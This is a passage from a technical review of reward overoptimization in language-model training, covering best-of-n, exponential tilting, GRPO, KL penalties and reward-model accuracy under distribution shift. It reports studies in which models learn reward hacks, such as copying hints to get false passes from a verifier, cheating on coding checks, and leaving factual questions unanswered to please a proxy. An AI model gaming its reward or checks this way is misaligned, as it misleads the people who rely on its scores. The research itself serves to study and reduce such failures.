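They also looked for such failures in existing sets of model answers, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation. They deliberately produced another failure by hiding the question from a reward model that was scoring answers to MATH problems. Accuracy under best-of-n then peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen by 6 percentage points. Answers in the top 1% of scores were 3.1 points less likely than average to be correct, compared with 5.4 points more likely when the reward model had the question. The answers were the same in both conditions, so neither the base policy nor its distance from good answers had changed.

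### One proxy, three outcomes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which the base policy can produce three outputs for a single prompt.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

On base outputs, the proxy is positively correlated with true reward because it correctly ranks A above B, and C is rare. The base policy's average true reward is 0.743. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by exp(0.62/β), exp(0.48/β) and exp(0.64/β), respectively, and then renormalizes them. At β = 0.05, the probabilities are 89% for A and 5% each for B and C, and average true reward rises to 0.857. At β = 0.005, they are 31% for A and 69% for C, and the average falls to 0.555. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches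 100% and average true reward falls toward 0.4.

If we swap the true rewards of A and C but keep the same base policy and proxy, the rare output becomes the good one, as shown in the second row below. In the third row, C is still the best output, but A is now better than B.

| True rewards of A, B, C | Base policy | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.743 | 0.857 | 0.555 | 0.400 |
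| 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.438 | 0.745 | 0.900 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.508 | 0.605 | 0.807 | 0.900 |

Each column contains the same policy in all three rows, with KL divergences of 0, 0.47, 2.30 and 3.91 nats from left to right. Only the true rewards differ. True reward rises and then falls in the first row, falls and then rises in the second, and only rises in the third. In the last two rows, strong optimization helps and the best output is 3.9 nats away, much farther than in the first, so a rule that more distance means more hacking would be wrong for both.

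### How often true reward can turn

The three rows differ in the order of the true rewards when the outputs are listed from lowest proxy reward to highest. The order is 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 in the first row, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 in the second, and 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 in the third. Each list rises and falls in the same pattern as its row in the table.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, gave a theorem about such curves. They concluded that as optimization becomes stronger, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. Their conditions are:

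- Stronger optimization always shifts probability toward higher proxy rewards. For any two scores, the higher one gains relative to the lower one.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the strength of optimization increases with its proxy reward.
- True reward is bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting both meet the first two conditions when scores have no ties. But the theorem is too strong as stated, because it doesn't limit how often true reward goes up and down as proxy reward increases. Let u be an output's proxy rank, the fraction of base outputs that score below it, and suppose true reward is 1.014u − u⁵ + 0.462u²⁵. This function is bounded and non-negative, but average true reward under best-of-n is 0.358 at n = 1, 0.435 at n = 3, 0.371 at n = 20 and 0.469 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a result about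 averages of a fixed function to one that changes with n.

Gui and colleagues proved a correct version of this claim, which uses a plot of average true reward against proxy rank. The curve of true reward against n under best-of-n can have no more turns than this plot. If the plot rises to one peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak, so it is safe to stop at the first n where true reward no longer increases. The function above turns twice, so the result allows two turns in its best-of-n curve.

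This also explains when hacking can begin. Best-of-n selects an output of rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its selections concentrate near the top as n grows. If two tasks have the same plot except among the top fraction δ of scores, their average true rewards at a given n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true reward. If the proxy goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of scores, the damage is at most 1% of the range with 10 samples but can reach 63% with 1,000. An exploit twice as rare takes about twice as many samples to do the same damage, wherever the good outputs are. A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested may therefore fall at larger n.

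### Pass-or-fail rewards

When every accepted output gets the same reward, the calculation is simpler. For one prompt, let p be the base probability of a genuine pass and q the base probability of a false pass. Because tilting preserves the ratio between outputs with equal rewards, the genuine share of accepted outputs is the same for every β:

genuine share = p / (p + q)

Best-of-n gives the same share. If at least one of the n outputs passes, the selector picks at random among those that do, and each of them is genuine with probability p/(p + q). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the resulting success rate:

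true success = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ)

The second factor, the probability that at least one output passes, approaches 1 as n grows, so true success rises toward p/(p + q) and never falls. The following results are for q = 0.01 and three values of p.

| p | Genuine share of passes | True / false passes, n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97.6% | 40% / 1% | 97.5% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 2.4% |
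| 0.01 | 50% | 1% / 1% | 13.8% / 13.8% | 50% / 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 100% |

The ratio of genuine to false passes is p/q, and its logarithm is the distance to the exploit minus the distance to the target. For p = 0.4, that is 4.6 − 0.9, or 3.7 nats in favor of genuine passes. A rare target is dangerous only if the exploit is not correspondingly rare. If both kinds of pass were a thousand times rarer, the target would be 7.8 nats away instead of 0.9, but once optimization found any passes, 97.6% of them would still be genuine.

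There is reason to expect that it often won't be. If a verifier accepts a fixed fraction f of wrong outputs, then q = f(1 − p), which barely changes as p falls from 1% to 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this assumption and derives a higher expected share of false positives on problems that need more attempts before any output passes. Under this assumption, the hypothesis holds for pass-or-fail rewards. The assumption needs to be tested on real verifiers, whose false-positive rates may change with difficulty.

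Averaging over prompts can make it look as though optimization has made the verifier less reliable, even when the genuine share of accepted outputs on each prompt has stayed the same. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0, all with q = 0.01. With one sample per prompt, false passes make up 4.8% of all accepted outputs. With 1,000 samples per prompt they make up 51%, because the prompts with p = 0 now yield an accepted output about as often as the others.

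If genuine and false passes receive different scores, the ratio between them does depend on β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes a general formula. In terms of p and q, tilting changes the ratio from p/q to (p/q) × (m₁/m₂), where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over genuine passes and m₂ is its average over false ones. If every output in a group has the same score, this becomes

log(genuine/false) = distance to exploit − distance to target − (exploit's score advantage)/β

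In Gans's example, A is 3.2 nats closer to the base model than C, and C scores 0.02 higher. The two are equally likely when 0.02/β = 3.2, or β = 0.00625. A is more likely when β is above that value, because C is rarer under the base model, but C's higher score makes it more likely once β falls below it. Where scores vary within a group, m depends mostly on the highest ones, so bad outputs with noisy scores can become more likely than good outputs with a higher average score.

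### How gradient training departs from ideal tilting

Training by gradient ascent does not generally keep the ratio p/q fixed. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that natural policy gradient follows the exponential tilt exactly, but that the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not. GRPO samples several outputs per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

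Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied ordinary gradient ascent against a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. In their simplest case, a model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of three groups: genuine passes, false passes and rejected outputs. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients,

rate of change of log(q/p) = (1 − p − q) × (q − p)

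The gradient for each kind of pass is proportional to its current probability, so the more common kind gets the larger update and becomes still more common relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward.

The effect is large in the two coding problems from the start of the report, where one of the base policy's attempts in a hundred passes by cheating. On the easy problem, half of the base policy's attempts are correct. When training has raised the pass rate to 99%, cheats make up 2% of passing programs under ideal tilting and 0.2% under gradient ascent. On the hard problem, one attempt in a thousand is correct, and at the same pass rate cheats make up 91% of passing programs under tilting and 99.9% under gradient ascent. Under gradient ascent, the share of outputs that are correct on the hard problem peaks at about 0.6%, when half of outputs pass, and then declines. So overoptimization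 can occur even when correct programs and cheats earn the same reward. In this model, gradient training widens the gap between easy and hard tasks, which supports the hypothesis more than ideal tilting does.

The same feedback can favor an exploit that is rarer than the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this feedback for individual outputs, each with its own logit. Suppose correct programs have a total probability of 0.5, spread evenly over 10,000 programs, and a single cheat has probability 0.01. The cheat is 200 times as likely as any one correct program, so its probability rises relative to each of theirs. A real language model shares parameters among similar programs, which probably lets correct ones reinforce each other and weakens this effect.

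Moya and colleagues derived a condition that covers shared parameters. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of genuine passes, false passes and rejected outputs, and let h be the false share of passes. That share grows exactly when

(s₂ − s₁)·(s₁ − s₃) + h |s₂ − s₁|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with h, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor false passes over correct ones. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the false share shrinks. The outcome therefore depends on both the base policy's two probabilities and what the model changes internally as it learns to pass.

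In simulations with a simple policy, how correctness changed depended on what share of passes were false at the start. When 10% were false, correctness rose throughout the run. When 30% were false, it rose and then fell, and when 50% were false, it fell from the beginning.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint produced a false pass. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% false passes and 40% rejected outputs. If the model had reproduced that mixture, ideal tilting would have kept genuine and false passes equal. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Correct outputs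 and false passes were about equally common in the fine-tuning examples, so a difference in distance is unlikely to explain this result. Copying may have been easier to learn, though the experiment did not test that.

A penalty on distance cannot reliably fix this. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer false passes without also risking fewer correct outputs. This is because the training data would be the same if the correct and incorrect accepted outputs were swapped. Their method adds correctness labels for some accepted outputs. With labels for a quarter of them, correctness in the digit task reached 95.2%.

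Ideal tilting can still give useful forecasts. *CriticHack* (2026) reweighted a robot policy's initial attempts at stacking cubes to predict, before training, which errors would be amplified by training on a visual reward model called Robometer. The predictions held in all three arrangements of the cubes. In the arrangement flagged as risky, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube by 68.8 percentage points more than training on the true reward did.

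## Experiments that track true quality as a model moves away from its starting point

In theory, true reward may rise, fall or change direction as optimization gets stronger, depending on where the proxy's errors lie. To test this with real reward models, most researchers use the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model takes the place of human judgment and provides the gold reward at every stage.

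Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They then optimized these policies against smaller proxy models, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold model labeled the proxies' training data but had no influence on the optimization, so its scores showed how much of the apparent improvement was real. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

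Single prompts are less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a proxy of 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
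| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but with more samples, wrong answers with higher proxy scores replaced it. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two simple formulas fit the average gain in gold reward:

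best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods and proxies. The previous section showed that the gain would be proportional to d if the proxy's errors were normal and independent of quality. So a describes the improvement such a proxy would give, and b describes how far a real proxy falls short of that as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

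Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd. Gao and colleagues published their coefficients only as graphs, so the values below are illustrative.

| Method | a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
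|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

Best-of-n reaches 6.25 nats with about 1,400 samples, but it would need about 200 billion to reach 25 nats. So with a good enough proxy, no one will be able to run best-of-n far enough to see true quality start to fall. In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak depends even more strongly on b, because a/b is in the exponent.

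The peaks are broad. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the peak's KL loses about 9% of the possible gain, and going to twice the peak's KL loses about 17%. Gold reward returns to its starting level only at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If rare targets make hacking worse, a should be smaller or b larger on tasks where the starting model rarely succeeds. Either change would make the peak lower and bring it closer to the starting model.

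Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very near the starting point.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the trends with openly available Pythia models and a different gold reward model. At the sample sizes that were feasible, overoptimization under best-of-n was hard to see until the proxy was trained on data with 25% label noise.

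True quality can also rise and then fall with newer kinds of proxy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against language-model judges that pick the better of two stories. In one run, the policy's Elo rating under a larger gold judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Another policy was trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which was much less accurate on a fixed test, yet its rating at that step was 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on when training stops.

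*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in quality when the proxy was a rubric, a checklist of criteria for grading answers. A model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical benchmark around step 240, then declined while its training score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

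### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient *b*, which governs the decline in gold reward, shrank steadily as the proxy got larger. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a*, which governs the early improvement, was the same for proxies of every size. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early improvement but postponed the decline. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it.

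Only one of their comparisons changed the starting model. They optimized 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same small proxy, and later against a larger one. The 6-billion policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the larger policy started closer to good answers, as its higher initial score suggests, that didn't delay the peak or reduce the exploitation. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the comparison covers just two model sizes and nobody measured how often either policy initially produced good answers or exploits.

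Reinforcement learning takes more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same effect, so true quality also began to fall at a larger KL under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

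Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

This result is compatible with the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a penalty prevented a large fall in true reward, if the penalty works by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. A developer who can see the gold reward can stop training at its peak, but one who can't needs another way to keep the policy from going too far.

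Even with a KL penalty, much of a model's gain in proxy reward can come from reward hacking, well before gold reward starts to fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty of β = 0.005, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. Gold reward leveled off instead of falling, but by the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so nearly all the late gains were unmatched. When they weakened the penalty to 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05.

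Collecting new preference data during training may allow the policy to go farther. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times, at equal intervals along a total distance d. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). The total for k rounds is

gain = d(a − b log d + b log k)

This curve peaks k times as far out as the original one, with k times the gain. With four rounds, the policy could move four times as far, or 16 times the KL, before reaching the peak. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from their fitted curve but did not test it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimization, with diminishing gains. If the formula is roughly right, the relevant distance is from the outputs on which the proxy was last corrected.

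### Methods without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy is in effect its own proxy, because its implied reward for an output is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is than it was under the starting model. There is no separate reward model to exploit, which one might hope would prevent overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings of β. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

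As KL grew, quality again rose and then fell. When β allowed a lot of movement, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse from there. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data support the general shape but don't favor either formula.

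The size of the starting model made a large difference here. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affects the peak, but they kept the proxy fixed while changing the policy. In DPO, a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, which probably explains the difference. As some evidence for this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implied rewards of smaller models followed summary length more closely, which suggests that these models had learned a cruder measure of quality. The weaker starting model may therefore have done worse for some reason other than its distance from good summaries.

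They also identified a reason, unrelated to reward, for models to move away from the base model. Suppose a base policy gives three outputs equal probability, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two outputs' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 0.1% and puts 99.8% on the third, which appears in neither comparison.

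In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods put substantial probability on sequences absent from the data. Some of the KL in these experiments therefore comes from probability drifting to such sequences, and the damage depends on which sequences gain probability.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they conclude that the achievable gain grows as

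√(min(log M, K))

With a small budget, the limit on K restricts improvement. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the base model brings no more improvement, because the policy can't learn from the data which of the remaining outputs are better.

They derive this from a simple model. There are many possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward, and an informed policy may use all the comparisons. In this model, no informed policy can gain more than

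σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses only the KL budget:

1. For any function f of the chosen response, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy. This is a standard inequality for KL divergence.
2. Let f be t times the response's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Because the base policy ignores reward, the average of exp(f) under it is at most exp(t²σ²/2).
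3. So t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, which means gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The informed policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The exact calculation also allows for prompts with no suitable compared response, which adds the 1 in log(1 + 2pM).

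Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. A policy that picks the best-ranked suitable response gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the budget is large enough. Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels lower the constant but not the growth rate.

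They then tested the dependence on M. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 pairs by adding prompts. At each value of M, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

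For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The results were similar under exponential tilting. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the √(log M) fit still explained about 95%. A line in log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two fits are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a linear function of log M between M = 600 and M = 300,000. Returns clearly diminish steeply, but √(log M) fits better than log M only for the two larger proxies.

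In practice, the supported distance grows slowly with the amount of data. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6. According to the rule, 500 times as much data therefore supports about twice the KL and √2, or about 1.4, times the gain. These ratios treat p as 1. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt (p = 0.01), log(pM) goes from 1.8 to 8.0, which supports more than four times the KL and about twice the gain. In both cases the extra data adds log 500, or 6.2 nats, to the budget.

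Under this rule, making a target ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the distance and requires ten times as many comparisons. This follows from the assumption that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any other response. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so they probably need fewer comparisons.

The theory explains a ceiling on improvement better than it explains hacking. In the proofs, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the data, so expected proxy reward always equals expected gold reward, and a larger budget can never reduce either. In this model, a policy that goes beyond log M nats stops improving but doesn't get worse. Gold reward declines only if the proxy is systematically wrong, as the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained evidently were. The experiments also leave the dependence on K mostly untested,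 because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the best result for each M. They left policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Why many reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty

Many developers have stopped penalizing distance from the initial model despite its possible harm. An early and influential example is *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model's outputs move far from the initial model's anyway when it learns to reason at length. It also replaces the reward model, which it describes as prone to hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, and *SAGE* (2026) lists several other methods that weaken or remove it.

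In the coding example, a penalty on distance from the base model can cancel out the reward for solving a hard problem. At β = 0.145, always solving the easy problem (0.69 nats away) incurs a penalty of 0.1, while always solving the hard one (6.9 nats away) incurs a penalty of 1.0, which equals the entire reward for passing. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) similarly argues that the usual penalty keeps models from finding lines of reasoning that the base model rarely produces. The penalty also favors cheating on the hard problem over solving it, because always cheating is only 4.6 nats away and incurs a penalty of 0.67.

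*DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty on its distance from the base model, and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from nearly zero to 50%. A model can evidently improve a great deal without the penalty, but this doesn't show that removing it caused the improvement. The reported steps from 30% to 50% add five other changes, and none of them isolates the penalty's effect. In December 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators* still noted a lack of experiments on how choices about the penalty affect the resulting models.

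The result is also weak evidence about the link between distance and hacking, because *DAPO* changed the reward along with the penalty. It rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which a simple program can check reliably. A model trained on such problems has few exploits to find, however far it moves. Gao and colleagues also set the penalty to zero in most of their runs, but they used learned reward models and saw overoptimization.

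*DAPO* still restrains the policy with clipping, as PPO does. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round of training or to lower it by more than 20%. But these changes are measured from the policy at the start of each round, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes, not the total distance it can move. A token whose probability grows by 28% in every round goes from 0.1% to about 50% in 25 rounds.

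*DAPO* also draws 16 outputs per problem and discards the problem for that round if all are right or all are wrong, which could matter more for rare targets. With a perfect verifier, this filter would keep the hard coding problem only 1.6% of the time. If one attempt in a hundred passes by cheating, the filter keeps the problem about 16% of the time, and in most of those cases every passing output is a cheat. The filter saves computation, but with an imperfect verifier it would train the model on hard problems mainly when the model has found an exploit.

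Restoring the KL penalty would not reliably prevent hacking either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without answer labels, where a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can do this by always giving the same final answer, whatever its reasoning. The KL penalty adds up over all the tokens that change, so changing a short answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning, which steers training toward the exploit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied models rewarded for their own certainty and found that a small KL penalty only moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

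Removing the penalty may do harm that single-attempt accuracy doesn't show. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems that a model could solve given many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level. Those models became less likely to produce some correct solutions that they could once find.

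### Distance travelled and distance to the target

These experiments vary how far a policy moves but nearly always keep the task the same. They are good evidence that optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually stops helping and often does harm. They give much less evidence about whether this happens sooner when good outputs are rare, because testing that would require separate curves for tasks that differ in how often the starting model succeeds.

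How researchers score quality makes such a comparison harder. A gold reward model gives a continuous score, which experimenters usually express relative to the starting policy's average. If a good answer means one in the top 1% of the starting policy's answers, the target is 4.6 nats from the starting policy on every prompt, easy or hard. The distance differs between prompts only if "good" has a fixed meaning, such as a correct program or a gold score above a set level.

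Existing data could answer part of the question. Aouad and colleagues have proxy and gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and they report results averaged over all the prompts. They could instead group the prompts by how often answers exceed a fixed gold score and fit a separate curve to each group.

In the closest existing comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two starting models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, against the same two equally accurate proxies, using the same prompts and training method. For the Qwen model, 41% and 43% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, compared with 61% and 66% for the Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Llama model being weaker, which left less room for training to improve its real quality, as the hypothesis predicts.

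But the two models also differed in how close they were to an exploit. One of the proxies gave high scores to answers that explain how to look something up without answering the question. On a set of 300 factual questions, before training against that proxy, the Qwen model answered 41% correctly and left 10% unanswered, while the Llama model answered 35% correctly and left 21% unanswered. Afterward, the Qwen model answered 21% correctly and left 67% unanswered, and the Llama model answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered.

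The Llama model started only slightly behind on correct answers but was twice as likely to avoid answering. Starting closer to the exploit could therefore explain its worse result at least as well as starting farther from the target. The starting model made little difference under best-of-64, which moves a policy by at most 3.2 nats. Across the three model families that Wang and colleagues tested, the false share of the gain was 37% to 44% with the least accurate proxies and 15% to 18% with the most accurate.

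## How accurate reward models are outside their training data

The hypothesis assumes that a reward model makes more errors as the policy's answers become less like the answers the reward model was trained on. The change in answers is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it later handles.

### Unfamiliar outputs and selected outputs

The prompts, the responses, or both can differ from a reward model's training data. Optimization also selects responses for their high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. This selection inflates scores even when every response resembles the training data. Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and normally distributed over the base policy's outputs, each with a mean of 0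 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has an average score of about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this effect regressional Goodhart and gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to extremal Goodhart. They give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better, which may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

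The two explanations differ on why rare targets are risky. If the proxy errs because outputs are unfamiliar, a target far from the base model is risky in itself, because the proxy is least reliable where the good outputs are. If the errors come from selection, a rare target is risky only because finding it takes a longer search, which gives overrated outputs more chances to be selected.

### Accuracy without selection

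LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of unfamiliar text in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project and English summaries, similar to its training data, that people had compared in pairs. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then checked how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary people had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

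| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for translating the prompts. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, grew only when the responses were translated.

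Losses of this size would probably slow improvement without reversing it. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent normal error, its accuracy on random pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Accuracies of 72.3% and 65.7% then correspond to correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs would raise true quality by 2.1 standard deviations with the first proxy and 1.5 with the second. (Disagreement among the human judges also lowers measured accuracy, so the true correlations may be higher.)

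LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. The reward model's accuracy fell as more of a response changed. Its confidence fell more slowly at first, which left it overconfident, but on heavily scrambled responses its confidence dropped too and its calibration became excellent. Overconfidence was therefore worst at moderate distances, which a policy in training probably reaches first. LeVine and colleagues caution that scrambled words don't represent any real shift, and that the human preferences may no longer apply to badly scrambled text.

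Even random prompts reduced the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected, so it probably judged summaries with little regard for the original text. A test of average accuracy may not reveal the harm this can do. When Gui and colleagues hid the question from a reward model, best-of-n started to fail much sooner.

### Good scores on a benchmark, poor results in training

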